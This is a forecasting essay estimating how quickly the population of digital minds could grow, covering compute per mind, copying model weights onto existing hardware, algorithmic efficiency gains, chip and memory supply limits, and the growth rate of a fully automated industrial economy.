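Shiller, writing in late 2025 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, considers four things to count: distinct individuals, the amount of cognitive work, the scale of welfare, and the effect on society. He chooses individuals and identifies them by the roles they fill for people. He estimates their number in two ways, by adding up likely demand for each use and by projecting the supply and efficiency of chips. Together, these estimates suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions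 by 2050, though the 95 per cent interval spans several orders of magnitude.

Some of Shiller's analyses also allow a system to count as a fraction of a mind. A system scores 1 to 3 on each of the five outward traits in Shiller's definition, and its "mindedness" is its total score squared, then divided by 225. A system with 15 points counts as a full mind, one with 10 points as 0.44 of a mind, and one with 7 points as 0.22. The squaring reflects Shiller's view that the traits matter more in combination. The formula is a reasonable guess, but a different one would give a different population for the same systems.

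Counting individuals makes sense for estimating how many friends or employees people will have. It works less well for measuring growth, because an operator can change the number of individuals at will. On a rack already running at full capacity, doubling the number of instances halves the speed of each one. The head count doubles, but the amount of thinking, and therefore the human-speed equivalent, stays the same.

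AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6 per cent of its computing power. That is a million minds if we count instances, but 50 million if we count human-speed equivalents. The second figure assumes that humans think at 10 words per second. With Epoch AI's figure of 380 words per minute (about 6.3 per second), the same copies would count as 79 million.

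Token speed doesn't measure the quality of an agent's thinking. An agent that produces 35 tokens per second runs at about four times the speed of human thought. Judging by GPT-5's record on METR's software tasks, an agent at that speed does somewhere between an eighth of a programmer's work and slightly more than one programmer's. The choice between these measures changes the number of human-speed equivalents by up to thirtyfold.

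The assumption that a mind running ten times as fast needs ten times the hardware is also only approximate. In the Kimi example, a single user with the whole rack would get answers only one and a half times as fast as each of 869 users sharing it. Very fast minds can therefore need far more hardware than the equivalent number of human-speed minds.

### What an error in h changes

The table uses the brain and emulation figures to estimate how many digital minds could run on 40 million H100-equivalents, each performing 10^15 operations per second. The last column shows how many times that population would have to double to pass the 8.2 billion humans alive in 2024.

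| Basis for h | Operations per second per mind | Minds on today's stock | Doublings to pass 8.2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith, low | 10^13 | 4 billion | 1 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10^15 | 40 million | 8 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^17 | 400,000 | 14 |
| Emulation, level 4 | 10^18 | 40,000 | 18 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 40 | 28 |
| Emulation, level 5 | 10^22 | 4 | 31 |
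| Emulation, level 6 | 10^25 | 0.004 | 41 |

At one doubling a year, the last column is also the number of years until digital minds overtake humans. Going from the low end to the high end of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 to 10^17, adds thirteen years to the wait but doesn't change the growth rate. Even level 6 emulations would overtake humans in 41 years, though they might well reach physical limits first, since they would need about two trillion times today's hardware.

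An error in h leaves the estimated growth rate unchanged only if h is wrong by the same factor every year. If each mind needs more computation as hardware improves, an estimate that holds h constant will overstate growth. In Davidson's projection, the number of copies rises only with the square root of the computation used for training. If the whole digital population followed that rule, the number of minds would grow only 1.6-fold a year when the hardware stock grew 2.6-fold, and r would fall from 0.96 to 0.48.

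However, Li finds from recent data that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These are continuous growth rates of 1.53 and 0.96 per year, so a count based on operations alone would have understated the growth rate by more than a third.

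## Copying minds onto hardware that already exists

Adding a copy of a digital mind to an idle machine means sending the stored file there, loading it into fast memory, and setting aside working memory for the new copy to keep track of what it is doing. AI companies already do something very similar in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and getting rewards for success. They often update the model's parameters on one group of chips and run the model on another, so they have to send the new parameters across every few minutes. Engineers have therefore measured how long this takes.

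### How long a copy takes

*AuroraRL* (2026), a paper on training models across distant sites, gives speeds of 100 to 800 gigabits per second for links inside a cluster and 1 to 10 gigabits per second for links between clouds. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so a one-terabyte model (about a trillion parameters at one byte each) crosses it in 20 seconds. If every machine that has the file passes it to another, the number of copies doubles every 20 seconds, and twenty doublings make about a million copies. The table shows the same calculation for an emulation of 10^15 bytes and for a slower link.

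| File | Link (gigabits per second) | Time per doubling | Time to a million copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model, 1 terabyte | 400 | 20 seconds | 6.7 minutes |
| Model, 1 terabyte | 10 | 13 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Emulation, 10^15 bytes | 400 | 5.6 hours | 4.6 days |
| Emulation, 10^15 bytes | 10 | 9.3 days | 6 months |

An emulation of 10^15 bytes is fairly small. Level 4 in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap needs eight times as much storage, so reaching a million copies over the faster link would take 37 days.

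Real systems pass files on this way. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ByteDance uses to send terabyte-sized models to thousands of chips. A central server keeps only a list of the machines that hold the model. A machine that needs the model reads it directly from the memory of a machine that has it, then becomes a source for others. For distant sites, it makes sense to send the file over the slow link once and then spread it locally.

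The table overstates copying times for two reasons. First, machines can forward each piece of a file as soon as it arrives, so in an ideal network a million machines could have the one-terabyte model within a minute. Second, an emulation would occupy thousands of chips, and if each chip had its own 400-gigabit link, it would need to receive only its own share of the file. Such a link could fill the fast memory of an Nvidia GB300, about 290 gigabytes, in six seconds, however large the whole mind was.

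But moving the file may be the quickest part of copying a model. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the engineers sent 260 gigabytes of parameters to the machines running their model after every training step. Sending them over the network took about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine, but the average update took 18.6 seconds because the software also had to gather the parameters, convert them to another format and load them. At that overall rate, the one-terabyte model would take 24 minutes to reach a million copies. Some of the conversion would be unnecessary when copying from one running model to another. Existing software could take tens to hundreds of seconds to update a trillion-parameter model, but *fabric-lib* (2025) reports doing it in 1.3 seconds by having every training chip send its part straight to the chips that need it.

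Instances of a language model on the same rack share one set of parameters, so adding another often requires only more working memory, with no files to transfer. Engineers have been reducing the memory each instance needs. With a context of a million tokens, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) needs a tenth as much as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The system can also save this memory to disk and reuse it for conversations that begin with the same text, so a new instance can continue from another's context without processing it again.

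Emulations probably couldn't share nearly as much. A brain keeps its memories in its connections, so two copies of one person would begin to differ as soon as they learned different things. Each would eventually need its own copy of most of the file.

Even the slower of these copying times are short compared with the time it takes to build computers. At Carlsmith's central estimate, today's chips could run 40 million minds. The one-terabyte model could go from one copy to 40 million in under nine minutes, filling all of that hardware. Unless each mind then started to need less hardware, the population could grow only as fast as the hardware stock, which has recently doubled about every seven months. The population's doubling time would therefore rise from 20 seconds to seven months, an increase of nearly a millionfold.

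### The first population

A new AI could have a large population on its first day, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. Its developers trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for GPT-4, the main training run took about 10^25 operations, and producing one token takes about 10^11. The computation used to train the model could therefore produce about 99 trillion tokens.

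A person thinking at 380 words a minute, day and night, would produce about 260 million tokens a year. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took as much computation as running one copy at that pace for 380,000 years. Assuming the training took 100 days, the same machines could run 1.4 million copies at once. If each copy needed 28 to 280 tokens per second to keep up with a person, as GPT-5 did on programming tasks, the number would be between 41,000 and 410,000. These figures are based only on the number of arithmetic operations, and memory limits would lower them.

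Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, roughly a thousand times the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The estimate relies on a framework in which training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. By the rule of thumb, a developer would have to train the AI on about 26 quadrillion tokens to be able to run 300 million copies for a year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects millions of instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

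The owner could also run copies on machines other than the ones that trained the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025. If running a new mind earned more than the other machines' existing work, their owners would have a reason to run it too. But developers usually want their training cluster back to train the next model.

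This burst happens once for each new kind of mind. It can add millions to the population at the start, but we can't infer the later growth rate from it.

Emulations would start differently, because people would make them by scanning a brain instead of by training. A scanning laboratory needs microscopes and a lot of image processing, but it wouldn't necessarily own enough computers to run a second copy of the result. The size of the first population would depend on whether scanning or cheap computing arrived last. If scanning arrived last, the first emulation could be running on a great many machines within days. It might be the only one for years if scanning worked before computers were cheap enough. Copying that first person would require no further scanning, but emulating anyone else would require a new scan.

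### Fitting more minds on the same chips

Even when all the hardware is in use and no more is being added, the population can still grow if h falls. In a report for Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

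The main benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on it for about 30 cents a question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna did as well less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. But the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 before dropping sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

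These are prices, but h is an amount of computation. A price can fall because software needs fewer operations, hardware gets cheaper, or companies accept lower profits. Roodman and Bye don't separate these causes in their summary, but other evidence allows a rough split.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives the best figure for software. It reports that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Counting only open models, which many companies sell in competition with each other, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware leaves an improvement of about 3.2-fold a year from better algorithms (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.8). For hardware, Roodman and Bye found that AI got cheaper six times as fast as computing did historically, which implies that the price of computing fell about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.5 gives 4.8, so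 a further factor of 2.7 is needed to reach 13.

On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for a little under half of the 13-fold fall and cheaper hardware for about a sixth. The rest comes from competition, subsidy, or software progress that Gundlach and colleagues didn't capture. These estimates come from different models and years, so this split is rough.

Only the software part of the 13-fold fall should count as a fall in h. The rest comes from cheaper chips, which already add to the hardware stock and would be counted twice, and a price cut doesn't let existing hardware run more minds. With the software figure alone, h falls at a rate of 1.17 a year, and a population on fixed hardware doubles about every seven months. Forethought estimates that the AI population would grow 25-fold a year, but if efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold, the population grows eightfold a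 year and doubles every four months.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found slower progress. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, adjusted for quality, prices fell by only about half in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to outweigh the lower price per token. Zhu measures the whole market, whereas Roodman looks for the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Roodman's method better fits the question of how fast a population could grow, but a cheap model that matches an older one on an exam may be worse at other tasks.

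Buyers may also prefer better minds to more of them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If owners always switch to the newest model, h can rise even while the hardware needed for any given ability falls.

### Efficiency as population growth

Digital minds could do some of the work of reducing h themselves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without new chips or new human researchers. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many automated researchers, so Tadepalli calls efficiency gains "population growth for AI labor".

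The feedback loop is much like Kremer's, with automated researchers in place of people. More researchers find more ways to save computation, and the saved computation can be used to run more researchers. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, and AI developers have already made some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

The loop speeds up if efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of all the research done so far. Tadepalli estimates that it doubles 1.07 times, dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year. To see why the threshold is 1, suppose that AIs do all the research. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the one before. At 1.07, the workforce has meanwhile grown 2.1-fold, so the next doubling takes about 5 per cent less time. At 0.83, an estimate from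 computer chess that Tadepalli also cites, the workforce has grown only 1.8-fold, so the next doubling takes 12 per cent longer.

The 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data don't establish which side of the threshold it is on. An explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough that the people doing them don't delay everything else. Taking over more tasks is not sufficient by itself, because it spreads the same chips over more work without adding researchers. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published estimates.

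Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli pools four estimates, three of which are between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth, 0.09, leaves out improvements that help only in larger training runs, and nobody could make the runs much larger on fixed hardware. Davidson (2026) accepts in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this dependence on scale weakens the case for an explosion. He thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training barely changes in that time.

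Tadepalli's population isn't quite a count of minds, because the model treats better work on the same task as higher efficiency, so one AI that becomes twice as good is equivalent to two. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which in practice would reduce the hardware available to run the researchers. Humans always keep some share of the tasks, so the model never reaches full automation. It is better evidence about the years leading up to the situation Shulman and Bostrom describe than about the situation itself.

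### Why the savings run out

If the computation needed to run a mind fell 3.2-fold each year, a mind that needs 10^15 operations per second today would need about 8 billion after ten years and about 70,000 after twenty. The latter is roughly what a mainframe computer could do around 1960. A human-level mind surely needs more than that, though nobody knows the minimum. The exact minimum makes little difference to how long the decline could last, because at this rate the requirement would fall a hundredfold in four years and a millionfold in twelve.

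Price declines already show some slowing. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, so the early figure probably overstates technical progress. The later rate is more relevant to a population of minds with one fixed ability.

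Emulations may have less room for savings in computing power. AI developers often reduce the computing power an ability needs by training a new, smaller model that gets the same scores, and it doesn't matter to them that it is a different model. An emulation, however, has to preserve whatever makes it that particular person. A small network trained to imitate someone could lack that person's memories, like the diary-trained model in Zanichelli and colleagues' example.

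Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that level 6 takes ten million times as much computation as level 4. If neuroscientists discovered that a level 4 simulation was good enough, the possible population could still grow by that factor. But they could make that discovery only once, and any later reductions in computation would have to come from better programming.

### Running minds faster

An owner with spare hardware can also speed up existing minds instead of adding new ones. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computer clocks already run millions of times faster than neurons fire. But running a mind faster also takes more hardware, and if the hardware needed is proportional to speed, the population in human-speed equivalents is the same either way.

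Whether a few fast minds or many slower copies would be more useful depends on the work. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress if they can't divide a problem, coordinate, and combine their results. A few fast minds would not need to divide the work as much. Extra speed helps much less when a mind spends most of its time waiting for laboratory experiments to finish. In that case, more copies would help by running more experiments.

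Running minds faster can also require a more than proportional increase in hardware, as in the Kimi K2.6 example. Where the increase is proportional, an owner with an urgent problem that can't be divided could replace a million minds running at human speed with ten thousand running a hundred times faster. The population would fall by 99 per cent, though every chip would still be fully occupied.

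## How fast the stock of chips and data centres grows

The stock of AI chips has recently been doubling about every nine months. If h stayed constant, the number of digital minds could grow at the same rate, 0.92 a year, which is about thirteen times the 7 per cent ceiling for human population growth. But much of the growth in chips has come from moving money, memory and factory capacity out of other uses, and that can't continue once AI takes up a large share of them.

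### What chip sales show

There is no register of the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates their number from sales. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, it splits reported revenue between chip models, divides each model's share by its price, and converts the resulting chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gives most of these estimates a margin of about 1.5-fold either way. As with h, an error by the same factor every year doesn't affect the growth rate.

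The seven-month doubling time used earlier comes from Epoch AI, which fitted an exponential curve to the computing power sold in each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from October 2026, starts in 2024 and gives 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months.

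Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the evidence too weak to tell. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, but had not yet reported any revenue from it, so the latest figures may only reflect a lull between generations. Quarterly figures are also noisy. For example, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, a pace that would mean 16-fold growth over a year.

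Both estimates describe sales, but the number of digital minds depends on the stock. Sales and stock grow at the same rate when growth is steady, but when sales growth slows, the stock's growth slows later. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the year's additions were about 13 million. If additions are 2.5 times as large in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million, or 2.7 times its level a year earlier, which is close to the 2.6-fold growth that Li found. If installation takes three months, about 40 million will be running in early December, the figure used in the earlier calculations.

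These counts ignore chips that wear out, which makes little difference at present. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the computing power sold five years ago was only about 1 per cent of what companies sell today. Wear would matter a great deal if growth stopped, because owners of chips that last five years would have to replace a fifth of them every year to keep the same number of minds running.

### The largest data centres

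The record for a single site has grown at a similar pace. The table lists some of the record holders and ends with one planned site.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.1 million |
| January 2028 | Hyperion, Louisiana | 3.7 million |

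Epoch AI fitted growth of 3.3-fold a year to the record, or a doubling every seven months. When it randomly varied the sizes and opening dates to allow for errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The planned step from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be a 3.4-fold increase in eighteen months, or a doubling about every ten months.

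The record is a poor measure of how many minds the world could run. Colossus 2 has less than 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the record can rise if companies just put more of their chips in one place. It is better evidence of how fast data centres can be built. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so builders have been able to keep up with the supply of chips, at least where they can get enough electricity.

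### How long the growth can last

The chip stock already grows faster than any human population could, but that doesn't prove that digital minds could keep outgrowing humans. Like Qatar's population, the chip stock has grown by drawing on the rest of the world. Human-run factories make the chips with money and materials that could have gone to other uses. In the terms Zaccone and colleagues use for robots, this is still Direct growth, whereas digital minds would need Replicative growth to keep outgrowing humans.

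Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware rose from $11.3 billion to $102.3 billion in two financial years. Growth has since been steadier, with the largest cloud companies raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year. Together, the two increases give growth of about 2.5 times a year (1.7 × 1.49), the same as the growth in sales. The match is partly luck, because the 70 per cent also covers buildings and other equipment, but it suggests that somewhat more than half of the growth comes from extra spending.

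Total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. In the table, investment is assumed to start at 1 per cent of world output in 2026 and keep growing by 70 per cent a year, while world output grows by 5 per cent a year in money terms. The last column is calculated by multiplying today's 40 million H100-equivalents by 2.5 each year and assuming that each mind needs 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's central figure.

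| AI's share of world output | Years from 2026 | Minds the chips could run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.3 | 850 million |
| 10% | 4.8 | 3.2 billion |
| 25% | 6.7 | 18 billion |
| 100% | 9.6 | 250 billion |

Roughly a quarter of world output goes to investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories. If AI spending kept growing at its present pace, it would equal all of that investment by about 2033, but its growth would surely slow well before then. Three to five more years of growth at that pace seems plausible to me only as an upper range for an economy that still runs on human labour.

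In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings. But in a later case study of Anthropic, Epoch concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to slow the leading developers.

If each mind needs as much computation as Carlsmith's central estimate, the chips could run more minds than there are humans in just under six years, when AI would use about 16 per cent of world output. If each mind needed 10^17 operations per second, overtaking humans would take nearly eleven years and cost more than the world produces. Human-run industry might therefore build enough hardware to run more digital minds than there are humans, but only if each mind needs fairly little computation. Beyond that point, as Epoch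 AI argues, the growth could continue only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

The stock would keep growing after spending levelled off. If chips still improved by 49 per cent a year, it would grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, and annual growth would then fall towards 1.5-fold. Even that rate (r = 0.40) is nearly six times the human ceiling, though it would last only as long as chips kept improving.

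### From lithography machines to running chips

Turning money into computing power requires a long production chain. The chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML has delivered only about fifty a year, and customers usually wait more than a year for one.

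Fabrication plants take longer to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

Once the plants exist, the remaining steps take months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. About eight weeks before shipping, TSMC packages it by mounting it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon that connects them. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. A buyer could therefore have working chips four to seven months after ordering if every plant had spare capacity, but may have to wait years for new plants if the existing ones are full.

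Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main constraint on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded by expanding its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Memory then became the scarcest part.

Advanced processors have been easier to get than packaging or memory, because the factories that make them also supply phones and personal computers. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced processor output. They could get more by outbidding phone makers. But if their use of wafers grew in line with spending, at 70 per cent a year, by about 2029 they would need as much as the whole world produced in 2025. After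 that, making more chips would require more plants and EUV machines.

### The memory shortage

In late 2026, memory supply limits the production of AI chips. Newer chips need much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. The three main suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines, so a lack of money is not limiting supply.

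The suppliers expect the memory shortage to last. SK Hynix's chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*), and in October the company still expected the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung expects it to get worse in 2027 and persist through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Both companies are investing more, but increasingly complex manufacturing limits how quickly they can bring new capacity into use (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

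These forecasts come from companies that benefit when customers fear a shortage. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, and SK Hynix's chief executive made his prediction on the day the company listed on Nasdaq. Some investors worry about a glut instead, and *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes how their doubts halted a rally in memory shares. A glut would show that factories can catch up with even this much demand within two or three years.

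Some of the memory AI is getting would otherwise have gone to other buyers. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes shortages across several industries. AI can't keep growing this way for long. If it already used half of the world's memory, for example, taking the other half would allow only one more doubling. Any further growth would have to come from new factories or from chips that do more with the same memory.

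### China's chip output

China has plenty of money and electricity, but export controls keep it from buying the most advanced chipmaking equipment and, since December 2024, much of the high-bandwidth memory it used to import. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there, compared with 72 per cent to the United States.

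Huawei's quarterly output rose from about 45,000 H100-equivalents in early 2024 to 132,000 in the third quarter of 2025, roughly doubling every year. In that quarter, Nvidia sold ten times as much computing power in B300 chips alone. The Huawei figures are rough, but the gap is too large to be explained by error in the estimates. Even a large industrial economy can't quickly replace the missing parts of this supply chain. An automated world economy would have an easier task, because it would start with working examples of every machine and the people or AIs who know how to build them.

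### Would chips hold back an automated economy?

People who study full automation disagree about whether chip production would still be the main limit on growth once machines do all the work. One side suspects that leading-edge chip production would be very hard to double every year with current technology, because the industry is extremely complex and extra spending might not make up for its long lead times. On this view, chips might become the bottleneck only after several doublings, when the economy has used up the easier ways to expand. The other side replies that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that the industry can offset long lead times by building more plants at once.

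The arithmetic in the reply about lead times is correct. If a plant takes L years to build and capacity grows at rate r, the capacity under construction must be e^(rL) − 1 times the capacity already running. If capacity doubles every year and plants take three years to build, seven plants must be under construction for every one in operation. An economy could do this if chip plants were a small part of its capital, but not if they were most of it.

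Chips' share of the economy depends mainly on h, the amount of computing hardware each mind needs. A B300 costs about $43,000 and provides 2.5 H100-equivalents, so at Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 operations per second, the chips for one mind cost about $17,000. The United States has more than ten times as much capital per worker, roughly $200,000 of buildings, machinery and infrastructure. If a mind needed 10^17 operations per second, its chips would cost $1.7 million, and the economy would consist largely of chip production.

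The two sides are also partly answering different questions. A model of the fastest possible growth can assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, including the half-built plants that today's economy lacks. With a three-year lead time, the plants that will open by the end of 2029 are mostly ones that companies have already started or are about to start, however much they invest later. A shortage of chips could therefore delay the first few doublings without limiting the long-run growth rate.

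Factories can make older types of chip without EUV machines, so using them would reduce the dependence on ASML. But older chips need more silicon and electricity for the same computation, which would increase demand for almost every other input.

A better estimate of h would do the most to settle the dispute. A model that treats leading-edge chips as a separate industry would also help, because economic statistics combine them with simpler electronics, which could hide a bottleneck. The next few years will provide a more direct test, as buyers are already offering to pay for new memory lines and EUV machines. TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years under similar pressure, but packaging is much simpler than making processors or lithography machines. If ASML is still delivering about fifty EUV machines a year in 2030, despite orders for several times as many, yearly doublings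 would look very difficult for any economy starting from today's factories.

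## How fast an automated industry could reproduce itself

A chip plant needs buildings, machine tools, chemicals and electricity, and the industries that supply these need buildings and machines of their own. Once chip production stops growing as a share of the economy, the stock of hardware can grow only as fast as the whole industrial base can build more of itself.

The calculation is easiest for an imaginary economy with a single industry, whose machines make everything, including more machines. Each unit of capital yields 1.2 units of output a year. The industry uses up 40 per cent of its output as materials, and 10 per cent of its capital wears out each year. If it reinvests all the rest, its growth rate is

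r = 1.2 × (1 − 0.4) − 0.1 = 0.62

and it doubles in 1.1 years.

Real economies grow far more slowly than this, even though their machines are about as productive. Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out capital. Full automation would remove this limit, because industry could then manufacture its own workers.

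### Many industries at once

When an economy has several industries, its growth also depends on the mix of industries. Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel. Each machine can produce either one new machine or one tonne of steel a year. A new machine contains 0.4 tonnes of steel, steelworks use up a fifth of the steel they make, and 10 per cent of machines wear out each year.

An economy with 150 machines grows fastest if 100 of them make machines and 50 make steel. The steelworks use 10 of the 50 tonnes of steel they produce, and the other 40 go into 100 new machines. The new machines equal 67 per cent of the stock, and subtracting the 10 per cent that wear out gives a growth rate, r, of 0.57. If half of the machines made steel instead, the economy would have surplus steel but build only 75 new machines, and r would be 0.40.

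Economists can do the same calculation for hundreds of industries with input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The most recent detailed American tables cover 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. If an economy reinvests everything it produces, its accounts balance when

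x = Ax + Dx + rBx

Here x lists how much each industry produces in a year. For each unit of yearly output, the matrix A gives the goods an industry uses up, D gives the goods it needs to replace worn-out capital, and the capital matrix B gives the buildings and equipment it must have. To grow at the rate r, the economy needs new capital of rBx. In the one-industry example, A is 0.4, B is 1/1.2 and D is a tenth of B, which again gives r = 0.62.

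In linear algebra terms, r is an eigenvalue and x is its eigenvector. For a realistic set of industries, only one solution has positive output in every industry. Its r is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate an economy can sustain with the same production methods, and its x is the mix of industries that achieves that rate.

### The estimate for American industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculated this rate for 398 American industries in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that machines do all the work and that production methods are otherwise those of 2017.

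The result depends heavily on how many hours a week factories run, because the same machines produce more if they also run at night. Binder uses four levels of factory use. The first is actual use, and the second removes idle time within existing shifts. At the third, every plant runs around the clock with pauses for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency. At the fourth, plants never stop. The table gives r for each level, and each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

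| Costs included | Actual use | Full shifts | Around the clock | Nonstop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computation | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. It would then grow at a rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, doubling every 14 to 9 months, if nobody consumed any of the output. The upper figure, for machines that run nonstop, is hard to believe because machines have to cool down and cutting tools wear out. It also depends on machines lasting as long when they run all week. Binder finds that the growth rate with nonstop operation would be about nine percentage points lower if machines wore out in proportion to use.

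Even 0.59 is about eight times the ceiling for human population growth. But sales of AI computing power have been growing faster than that, at a rate of 0.92. Full automation might therefore mainly make the growth of the hardware stock last longer, rather than speed it up.

### What the workers cost

Automated labour is a small part of the cost. Binder assumes a humanoid robot body that costs $30,000 and works almost without a break, replacing about four people on ordinary shifts. At $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots have cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but companies make them in small numbers. Binder thinks a price below $100,000 is plausible with mass production, because the robots use much the same parts as cars.

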